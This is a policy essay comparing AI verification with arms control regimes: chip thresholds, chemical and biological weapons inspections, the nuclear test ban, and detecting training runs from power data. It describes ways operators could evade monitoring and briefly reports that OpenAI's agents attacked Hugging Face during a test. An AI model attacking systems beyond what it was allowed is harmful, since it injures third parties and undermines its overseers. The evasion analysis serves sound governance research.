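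Chips also have far more lawful uses than plutonium. Banks, hospitals, universities and film studios have good reasons to own them, so possession is rarely suspicious. Nuclear safeguards already accommodate lawful use, since the IAEA exists to let countries have nuclear power without bombs. But the IAEA monitors a fairly small number of specialised sites, while a chip registry would be manageable only if it excluded small owners.

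Ignoring them becomes riskier as training becomes more efficient. The significant quantity for plutonium stays at 8 kg because the physics does not change, but better methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, it falls tenfold in

log 10 / log *g* years.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, a capability that once required 10^25 FLOP would require 10^24 after about 2.1 years, or after about 1.3 years if the factor is 6. The table shows how long various numbers of H100s would take to perform each amount of compute, again at 40 per cent utilisation.

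| Chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 585 days | 59 days |
| 5,000 | 59 days | 6 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 7 hours |

If the compute needed falls tenfold, 500 missing chips become as dangerous as 5,000 were before. If it kept falling by a factor of 3 each year for five years, about 20 chips would be enough. Nobody knows whether it will, and newer chips would reduce the number further.

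A regulator could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, but would then have to inspect many more people. A better defence of the threshold is that efficiency also helps the largest developers. The compute behind leading models has roughly doubled every six months, while the compute needed to match older capabilities has fallen about as fast. New dangers would therefore usually appear first in large data centres that inspectors can find, giving everyone else a year or two to prepare.

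The value of delaying a model by counting chips depends on the danger. Software companies can use a two-year delay to fix the flaws that a new model would exploit. But if a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, and no defence was ready in time, counting chips would only have postponed the problem. The IAEA makes a similarly limited promise. It says absolute assurance is impossible, and it aims to deter states through the risk of early detection.

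The hardest difference to overcome may be political. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are also two of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Each of the five gives the IAEA a list of eligible plants, and inspectors choose from that list. Even countries with full safeguards can withdraw nuclear material from inspection for some military uses, such as submarine reactors. Similar exemptions for AI would exclude from inspection the military data centres that rivals worry about most.

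Countries accepted nuclear inspections partly because they got something in return. The IAEA helps members in good standing obtain nuclear technology and training, and Krawec suggests looking for an AI equivalent. Access to chips or advanced models might persuade a country that has neither. The United States and China already have both, so each would have to want inspections of the other badly enough to accept them at home.

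## The chemical and biological weapons treaties, and inspecting technology with lawful uses

Chemical plants and biology laboratories are far more common than nuclear sites, and the same equipment can make a pesticide or a nerve agent, a vaccine or anthrax. Two treaties ban chemical and biological weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, inspectors visit factories around the world, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors. AI models resemble chemicals and microbes more than plutonium in that nearly everyone who uses them has a lawful reason.

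### Declarations and routine inspections

The CWC bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, but inspectors cannot observe intentions. The treaty therefore sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules, each with different checks. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have lawful uses, but in smaller quantities than Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene, which industry makes in bulk.

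Every year, governments collect figures from their chemical companies and declare them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW (2026) counted 66 states that had activities to declare and met the 31 March deadline. Inspectors visit some of the declared plants and compare what they find with the declaration. Small producers are exempt. The thresholds published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention range from 10 kg to 10 tonnes a year for Schedule 2 chemicals and are 200 tonnes a year for Schedule 3. When the convention had 191 members, inspectors made 241 industry visits a year, according to an OPCW announcement in Diplomat Magazine.

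These thresholds make sense against armies, which need chemical weapons by the tonne, but they offer little protection against small groups planning an attack, which would not file declarations. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made its own sarin and released it on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine visits check only what a government has declared. A member can also request a challenge inspection of any facility, declared or undeclared, on another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, called this the most significant part of the convention.

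The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the timetable. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It must then bring them to the site within 36 hours, and can spend up to 72 more disputing the site's boundary. It must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival, so a government that uses every delay has five days from the first notice. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors can take air and soil samples around the edge while they wait. Moving the chemicals out may therefore not be enough to hide that they were there, because traces can remain.

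Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. But it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by lifting part of a cover. If a site has too many buildings to inspect them all, the inspectors can choose some at random.

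No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW still trains its staff for them. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) argues that such inspections go unused when a great power protects the violator. An accuser also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. The unused right may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

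### What the inspectors missed in Syria

The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons stockpiles in 2023, and inspectors verified the destruction. This is a major achievement, but it covers only the weapons that governments admitted to having.

Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile. All the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014 have since been destroyed, but from that year on the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete. Its experts raised 26 issues with the Syrian government and had resolved only seven by February 2026.

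The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 allowed inspectors to visit undeclared sites with the new government's help and to interview officials of the old one. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* reported in May 2026 that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Britain's *National Statement* at the OPCW's 113th Executive Council that autumn welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August.

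The inspectors noticed early that the declaration was wrong, which inspectors in Iraq had failed to do before 1991. But they could find out what was missing only after the government changed. Evidence of a violation also doesn't always end it. In November 2026, Britain told the convention's members that Russia was still using toxic chemicals in Ukraine, and called Russia the gravest threat to the convention.

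### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but its negotiators left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted on-site inspection. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that the United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons. It saw little military value in them, so it assumed the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat.

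The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. Foreign scientists could not investigate there until 1992. By then, defectors had exposed the programme (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

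Inspectors might not have found the programme through routine visits, since much of its equipment looked like any other laboratory's. But a team that could take samples in Sverdlovsk soon after the deaths would have had a good chance of disproving the claim that contaminated meat had caused them.

In the 1990s, governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the effort had failed by the end of 2002. Wasil and colleagues attribute the American decision to worries about companies' confidential information. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) also mentions disputes over biodefence and export controls. In December 2022, the treaty's members set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen it, including its compliance and verification. Daley notes that the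 treaty still had no standing verification regime as of August 2026.

### Why one industry accepted inspectors and the other did not

Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain the prospects for arms control. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its peaceful use. When it is low, inspectors need to look closely. After the First World War, for example, Allied inspectors had to decide which machines in German factories were for making weapons, and the firm Rheinmetall disguised its artillery production as railway work.

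Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, close inspection reveals many secrets unrelated to the treaty. A widely used technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart therefore falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but would reveal too much by accepting them.

Chemicals and modern biotechnology score the same on both variables. Their military uses are hard to distinguish from their peaceful ones, and their weapons are confined to small specialised military units while their peaceful uses are spread throughout the economy. The two variables alone therefore cannot explain why only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors.

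Vaynman and Volpe argue that the two industries had different amounts to lose. By the 1990s, chemical manufacturing was a mature business with relatively few secrets worth stealing. Its plants posed a danger to workers and neighbours, so they were already used to government inspectors, and the industry helped to write procedures that protected commercial information. Biotechnology companies were competing to make discoveries, and they strongly opposed inspection. This account is convincing, but Vaynman and Volpe reached it after the outcomes were known. It also adds two factors to the theory, namely how valuable the companies' secrets were and whether their own governments already inspected them.

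The table places AI beside the older technologies. The entries for AI are estimates.

| Technology | Telling forbidden use from permitted use | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | Easy | Low | Treaties with limits that states could check |
| Chemicals | Hard | High in industry, low in armed forces | Ban with inspections |
| Pathogens | Hard | High in industry, low in armed forces | Ban without inspections |
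| AI training clusters | Easy to find, hard to tell what they are doing | High in both | No treaty |
| Use of AI models | Very hard from outside | High in both | No treaty |

Daley puts AI training clusters between missiles and biotechnology. The clusters are easy to find, but one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who asked enough questions to identify a forbidden training run could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power. This makes AI harder to inspect than chemicals or biotechnology, where armed forces had relatively little to hide from inspectors.

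Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession, because everyone can see an attack. But a violation is seen only after it has caused harm, and the victim of an AI-enabled cyberattack may not notice it or may be unable to tell who was responsible.

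### What an inspector could check at an AI company

Both conventions already forbid making a weapon, whether or not an AI model helps, but treaty inspectors don't visit the companies that run the models. Kiyaei and Roul (2025), in *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, urged the CWC's members to address the threat of people using AI to make weapons.

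A fermenter, to use Daley's example, can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Most misuse of AI happens during inference, when a customer sends requests to a finished model, and the purpose of a single request is often similarly unclear. A security team and a spy, for example, would word a request to find a network's weak points the same way. The spies in the GTG-1002 campaign exploited this by splitting their attacks into innocent-looking tasks.

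Unlike the owner of a fermenter, an AI provider can record every request and answer. An inspector could check whether the provider looks for misuse competently and acts on what it finds, without having to read all the records.

| What to check | What an inspector could do | How a provider or customer could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | Pick accounts with access to restricted abilities at random and ask who is behind them | Use a reseller or a shell company |
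| Misuse detection | Stage harmless imitation attacks from undercover accounts and time the response | Recognise the inspectors' accounts and watch them more closely |
| Incident records | Follow a sample of alerts from the first warning to the final decision, and compare them with victims' records | Delete alerts or never record them |
| Refusals | Send forbidden requests in many wordings, mixed with lawful ones that look similar | Give inspectors a stricter version of the model |

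The incident records may be the most valuable of these. OpenAI's staff received several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and an inspector reading the file on the first alert could have asked why the test was still running. In the Medicare case, the file would have shown that OpenAI knew of a break-in it had not yet reported.

The number of accounts a provider has closed would be a poor measure of how well it watches for attackers. Suppose it has 10 million accounts, of which attackers use 100, and its software flags 99 per cent of the attackers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 99 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers, so about one flag in a hundred is correct. Staff who see so many false alarms have a reason to make the software less sensitive or to only glance at each case. An inspector would need to know how many staged attacks the software missed,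 how many innocent customers it flagged, and how long staff spent on each case.

Managed access would need different rules at an AI company. The CWC lets a host log off its computers because they are usually irrelevant, but an AI company's computers contain the evidence. The company could hide customers' names and let inspectors read selected records on its premises. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept, which would matter a great deal when the records contain private conversations.

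A five-day wait would also be far too long. A chemical plant may still have traces in its soil after the owner has emptied it, but a provider could delete a log in minutes and leave inspectors nothing to examine. The provider would have to store its records from the start in a form it could not alter unnoticed, perhaps with a copy of each log's digital fingerprint held elsewhere.

### What inspection would miss

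Even perfect inspections of every provider would miss some misuse. Nobody screens the users of an open-weight model that runs on private computers. A government that wants to attack its rivals can run its own model in an undeclared data centre, much as Syria kept undeclared bombs. A provider that answers to that government might help conceal it.

Inspectors would also miss a customer who asks a few reasonable questions and does the harmful part alone. The chemical thresholds work because a military stockpile takes tonnes of material, but a conversation does not become dangerous at any particular length. Provider inspections are better suited to detecting long hacking campaigns, which take thousands of requests, than advice to a would-be poisoner, which might take ten.

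An attacker who divides the work among several companies is a partial exception, because an inspectorate with access to all of them could compare payment details or targets. But it would need customer information from competing firms in rival countries, which those firms and countries would be very reluctant to provide.

Inspection would still be useful against misuse of well-run commercial services. So few companies offer the most capable models this way that a small team could visit them all, whereas by 2002 biological equipment had spread too widely for that. The companies guard their secrets as closely as biotechnology firms did, but they could become less secretive if national regulators start to inspect them first. Australia's planned duty to report AI incidents, for example, would require companies to prepare some of the records a foreign inspector would want to see.

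### Uppsala University's study of verification

In April 2026, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre brought together about 60 people for two days to draw lessons for AI from its database of arms control treaties. One group, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, gave 31 agreements a score from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six things:

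- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether the inspectors are independent
- whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
- provisions for states to use their own means of surveillance, such as satellites
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover

START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored highest at 58.69. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.82 and the BWC only 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. Verification was strongest where two equal rivals could demand it of each other, and weaker in treaties with many members.

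The general finding is plausible, but the scores are a rough guide at best. The Antarctic Treaty lets its members inspect one another's stations at any time, yet it scored 17.35, slightly below a convention with no inspectors. The Iran deal is an awkward example of equality, since only Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Wan and colleagues do not discuss the CWC, which has nearly every country as a member and some of the most intrusive inspections anywhere.

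For AI, they expect reporting duties and automatic triggers to be more feasible than deep access to systems or training data. They also conclude that verification works best when it prioritises access and triggers. If both judgements are right, the AI agreement that states are most likely to accept would lack deep access, one of the two features that matter most for verification.

### An inspectorate modelled on the OPCW

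Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same database to design an inspectorate for a future AI treaty, setting aside whether states would agree to one. They found that the parties to bilateral treaties nearly always inspect each other, while treaties with many members use an international body's inspectors about 47 per cent of the time. They consider this a strong precedent for a new body, though that is less than half. A better argument for one is that a neutral inspector's findings are harder to dismiss as propaganda.

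The proposed organisation would work with industry as the OPCW does, but most of its monitoring would be remote and continuous. A network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, along with readings that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit sites where the network detected an anomaly or a state requested a check, and would routinely visit the most important facilities. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

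The automatic trigger is the best idea in the proposal because it addresses why challenge inspections go unused. But it would need to be very accurate. If the network monitored 1,000 data centres, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm at each one every day, it would set off about 365 needless inspections a year, around 50% more than the OPCW's 241 industry inspections. Governments would argue over how sensitive to make the trigger, and the accused state could still refuse to admit inspectors, as Iran has done with the IAEA.

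Andersson Sundén and colleagues also acknowledge problems with pay and with keeping up with the technology. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A team of 100 would cost roughly $10 million a year at inspectors' salaries and at least $50 million at AI company salaries, which governments could afford if they cared enough. Keeping up with the technology may be harder. The CWC's procedures have changed little since 1997, but AI inspectors would have to revise theirs continually.

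The larger weakness is that the proposed network is designed mainly to detect unusual computing, so it would be better at finding secret training runs than misuse. A few spies using a commercial model would add almost nothing to a data centre's electricity use, and their pattern of requests could look like any software company's. The routine visits would be more useful against misuse because inspectors could examine a provider's screening, alerts and incident records without waiting for an anomaly, and a visit alone would not make a company look guilty.

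## The nuclear test ban, and detecting AI training from outside

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three foreign inspections a year to check that it was not testing nuclear weapons underground. The United States asked for seven. Both governments said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site in doubtful cases. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer let underground tests continue.

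Inspectors who monitored AI from a distance would have the same difficulty. They can use satellite images and power readings to find data centres that may be breaking a rule, but some of those sites will be following the rules, and governments would have to agree on how many suspected sites inspectors could visit.

### Why the two sides could not agree on a number

When talks began in Geneva in 1958, only one nuclear test had taken place underground, and seismologists had one accepted way to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should move the ground upwards at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations should record a downward movement. If the event was weak, background noise hid this first movement and seismologists could not tell which it was.

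The American figure began as a share of these unidentified events. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that in 1960 the United States proposed inspecting about 30 per cent of them, which it expected to mean 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion, but by the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

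The American demand fell as the estimates improved. By August 1962, US researchers expected only 10 to 15 sizeable unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union. Washington reduced its demand to between eight and ten visits that autumn, and to seven by February 1963, according to Time.

Soviet negotiators took these reductions as proof that the earlier figures had no basis. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records an argument about this in 1963. William Foster, who led the American side, doubted that any exact formula linked the quality of the instruments to the number of visits, and said the number also depended on political judgement. His practical objection to three visits was that the United States would have to save one until almost the end of the year. The Soviet side, which worried about spying, refused to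 admit inspectors eight to ten times a year.

Suppose 15 unidentified events occur in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which events to visit at random. They would find the test 47 per cent of the time with seven visits and 20 per cent of the time with three. If three of the 15 events were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 88 per cent with seven visits and 52 per cent with three. A government that needed a series of tests would therefore have taken a serious risk even under the Soviet offer of three visits.

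Seismology cannot settle whether a 52 per cent risk is enough to deter cheating. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept. Even agreement on a number might not have saved the treaty. Richards and Zavales think a complete ban probably lacked the support it needed in Congress.

In the three decades after this failure, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Yet by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor such tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Even in March 1963, The Harvard Crimson reported that advances in detection made the American demand for inspections look unwarranted.

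### The International Monitoring System

In 1996 governments agreed on the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce it, runs a worldwide network of sensors called the International Monitoring System. The table gives the network's progress at the end of 2025, from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

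| Type of station | What it detects | Stations certified |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 155 of 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 of 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 54 of 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 73 of 80 |

The sensors make up for one another's weaknesses. A seismic wave reaches different stations at different times, which lets analysts calculate where it started. If it started deeper than anyone can drill, it came from an earthquake. Analysts also compare the first waves with slower ones that travel along the surface, which are relatively weak after an explosion. But a large chemical explosion looks much like a nuclear one on a seismograph. Radioactive gas can show that an explosion was nuclear, although the gas has to leak out of the ground and drift to a station.

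The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Seismic stations registered the February 2013 test within minutes, but a station in Japan did not pick up radioactive xenon from it until almost eight weeks later.

North Korea announced its tests, so nobody had to prove that they had happened. A much harder case arose in February 2026, when the United States accused China of carrying out a secret test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. A US official put the alleged test's magnitude at 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The CTBTO (2026) replied that its network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Eleven days later, it confirmed that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at about the time the United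 States had given. Both were far below the 500-tonne threshold.

The sensors alone cannot settle such a dispute. Inspectors might have found radioactive traces if they had reached the site soon afterwards, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. That requires nine more ratifications, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

### Finding a data centre from a distance

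An AI agreement would also need a way to find undeclared sites. A data centre is easier to look for than an explosion because it stays in one place and uses electricity continuously. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW). At that rate, 100,000 would draw about 100 MW, or nearly 130 MW if every server ran at its maximum rated power.

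Investigators could look for such a site in several ways:

- Satellite photographs can show its cooling equipment, and infrared images can show the heat it gives off.
- Electricity records can show that it uses a large and steady amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night.
- Suppliers' records can show who bought the specialised parts that a data centre needs besides chips, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

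Public information already shows where some of the world's leading AI chips are and who owns most of them. The research organisation Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites that hold about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

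Small sites are much harder to find because, as the table shows, the signs disappear as a site shrinks. The last column gives the time each site would need to perform 10^25 FLOP if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

| H100 chips | Power | Cooling | What it could be mistaken for | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Another large data centre | 29 days |
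| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any medium-sized business | 8 years |

A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. By contrast, 100 chips and their equipment fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones in the sample.

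The number of candidate sites also grows quickly as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, though it probably missed some. The same researchers put the number above 0.1 MW at between 10,000 and 30,000. Not all of these sites run AI, and facilities in other industries can look similar. For example, the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which can draw as much as 500 MW.

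These figures apply only if the owner is not trying to hide the site. A government could put its chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, or generate its own electricity so that no utility has a record of it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

### Telling training from other work

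Once inspectors know about a data centre, they still have to find out what it is doing. The chips' own software can report this, but the owner controls that software and could make it report falsely. Readings from a meter on the power supply are harder to falsify, but someone has to install the meter, so it can help only at sites where the owner lets inspectors in.

To train a model, a chip repeats three stages many times. It runs data through the model, works backwards to find how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. Inference needs only the first stage. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

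Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether a meter could detect this. They clamped a coil round the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100, and measured the current ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 open-weight models and 25 states in which the chip was idle or doing non-AI work. A program trained on some of the recordings sorted the others into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even though the recordings it was trained on included none of the same models.

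The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed the training by between 28 and 69 per cent. They tested the program on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth disguise was to train only a small add-on to the model, in short bursts between stretches of inference. The program detected between 48 and 88 per cent of that training, and at least 98 per cent once the researchers added a rule to detect the dip in power during an update.

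These results are encouraging, but they come from a single chip. Seismologists learned in the 1960s that an instrument calibrated in one place can give misleading readings in another. In 1960 both superpowers were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. That magnitude later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site.

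In a follow-up that November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) made 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. He taught a program to recognise only the permitted work and flag anything else, so it did not need to recognise every disguise. He hid 188 short episodes of training among periods of inference, and the program detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

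One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate. But if every chip had its own monitor and that rate held, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore most of them and look for alarms from many chips at once.

The method also depends on the recordings used to set the alarm threshold containing only permitted work. Kimpson found that a cheater could corrupt them by secretly training a model for a minute and a half of the 28 minutes that inspectors recorded. The program then missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

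Inspectors may not get close enough to measure individual chips, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single power meter for a whole site. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeatedly calculate and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts if a chip overheats or slows down, and the researchers tracked it with a sonar technique for following sounds that change pitch.

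The researchers' method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They estimated that an owner who wanted to conceal training would need 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. A 30-day run would then take 58 to 110 days on the same chips, giving inspectors more time to find it by other means.

The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated all the power readings in this study. The method detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work that repeats about once a second can trigger a false detection. It works only when the chips train in step with one another.

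### Training spread over many sites

Companies usually train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange so much data. In distributed training, each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results, so they exchange much less data and can be far apart. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that small and medium-sized sites, with 5,000 chips each for example, could carry out a large training run together.

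Twenty such sites would together have 100,000 chips, but each would draw only about 5 MW, too little for satellites to detect the site reliably. A power meter might show that one site was training a model, but this would be weak evidence of a violation, since companies lawfully train many small models. Inspectors would see the violation only if they knew that the sites were working together and added up their compute. If the sites were in several countries, no single government might have all the figures.

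Distributed training has drawbacks for anyone trying to cheat. It is likely to be less efficient, and the sites still have to send each other data, which someone might notice. More people also know about the project and could report it. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless think that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, so remote detection would mainly serve to check a chip inventory.

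### Thirty innocent sites for every violator

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 data centres and one of them is secretly training a forbidden model. Inspectors have a method that flags 97 per cent of violators but also 3 per cent of innocent sites. The 3 per cent is an assumption, because Gargiulo and Kulp's 97 per cent is the share of recordings their program sorted correctly, which does not give a false-alarm rate for a whole data centre.

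The method will flag about

999 × 0.03 ≈ 30

innocent sites, and probably the violator as well. The chance that any particular flagged site is guilty is therefore only about 3 per cent. If inspectors choose among the flagged sites at random, their chance of finding the violator depends on how many they can visit.

| Visits allowed | Chance of finding the violator |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9% |
| 7 | 22% |
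| 16 | 50% |
| All flagged sites | 97% |

This would repeat the dispute of 1963. A government that feared a secret project would want to visit all the flagged sites. The government that owned them could correctly reply that nearly all of them were unrelated to any such project and that 30 visits would reveal a great deal about its companies and armed forces, and it might offer three visits instead.

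A second test that also had a 3 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag only about one of the 30 innocent sites, if its errors were independent of the first test's. But two power meters would probably make the same errors, because a scientific simulation that repeated every second could trigger a false alarm on both. Nuclear monitors have an advantage because an earthquake that resembles an explosion does not release xenon. For AI, the best second test may be something unrelated to power, such as a supplier's records or a report from an employee.

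Governments could also agree to inspect a fixed share of the flagged sites instead of a fixed number, as the United States proposed in 1960. The number of visits would then fall automatically as the instruments improved, and nobody could claim that the lower number showed the old one was baseless. But a government that wanted more visits would have a reason to make the detector more sensitive, so a neutral body would have to set the sensitivity.

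Better instruments might eventually have settled the dispute over nuclear tests, but it is less certain that they would settle one over AI training. Seismologists had decades to study earthquakes and explosions whose physics stayed the same. AI developers keep changing how they train models, and a given level of ability needs less compute each year, so the sites that matter will get smaller and harder to tell from ordinary ones. Daley adds that as software gets better at detecting forbidden training runs from meter readings, it will also get better at extracting secrets from the same readings. A government might therefore become less willing to allow the meters just as they became accurate enough for verification to require few inspections.

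## Warhead inspection, and checking AI workloads without exposing secrets

Power meters and site visits could show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model, but they could also expose its owner's military plans and trade secrets. Nuclear negotiators faced the same problem with missiles and warheads. They found some ways to confirm that a rival was keeping its promises while learning little else, and engineers are now trying to do the same for AI chips.

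### When reassuring a rival helps it attack

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring under an arms agreement must be likely enough to reveal cheating without giving the monitoring state too large a military advantage. The paper calls the conflict between these aims the transparency–security trade-off.

After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, UN inspectors could not rule out secret weapons work in Iraq without entering Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioning his Special Security Office, whose job included hiding weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the office also guarded him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had already infiltrated some inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect Saddam, while senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence of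 hidden weapons. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Saddam may also have wanted to keep his enemies unsure whether he had such weapons.

Inspections can reveal weakness as well as strength. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, and Britain objected to these partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

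A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model shows how the two requirements interact. A state will keep an agreement if

chance of exposure × reward for complying ≥ expected gain from cheating.

Suppose two states together gain 10 by avoiding an arms race, and the monitoring state can pass some of this to the other as a reward for complying. The other state expects to gain 3 by cheating. If inspections would let the monitoring state gain 7 by attacking, it must keep at least 7 of the 10, or it would do better to attack. That leaves at most 3 for the reward.

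| Monitoring | Chance of exposure | Gain from attacking | Largest reward | Expected loss from cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies only | 20% | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | No |
| Inspectors who can go anywhere | 80% | 7 | 3 | 2.4 | No |
| Inspectors who see very little | 60% | 2 | 8 | 4.8 | Yes |

Inspectors who see less can therefore sustain an agreement that more thorough inspectors would ruin.

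### What missile inspectors could see

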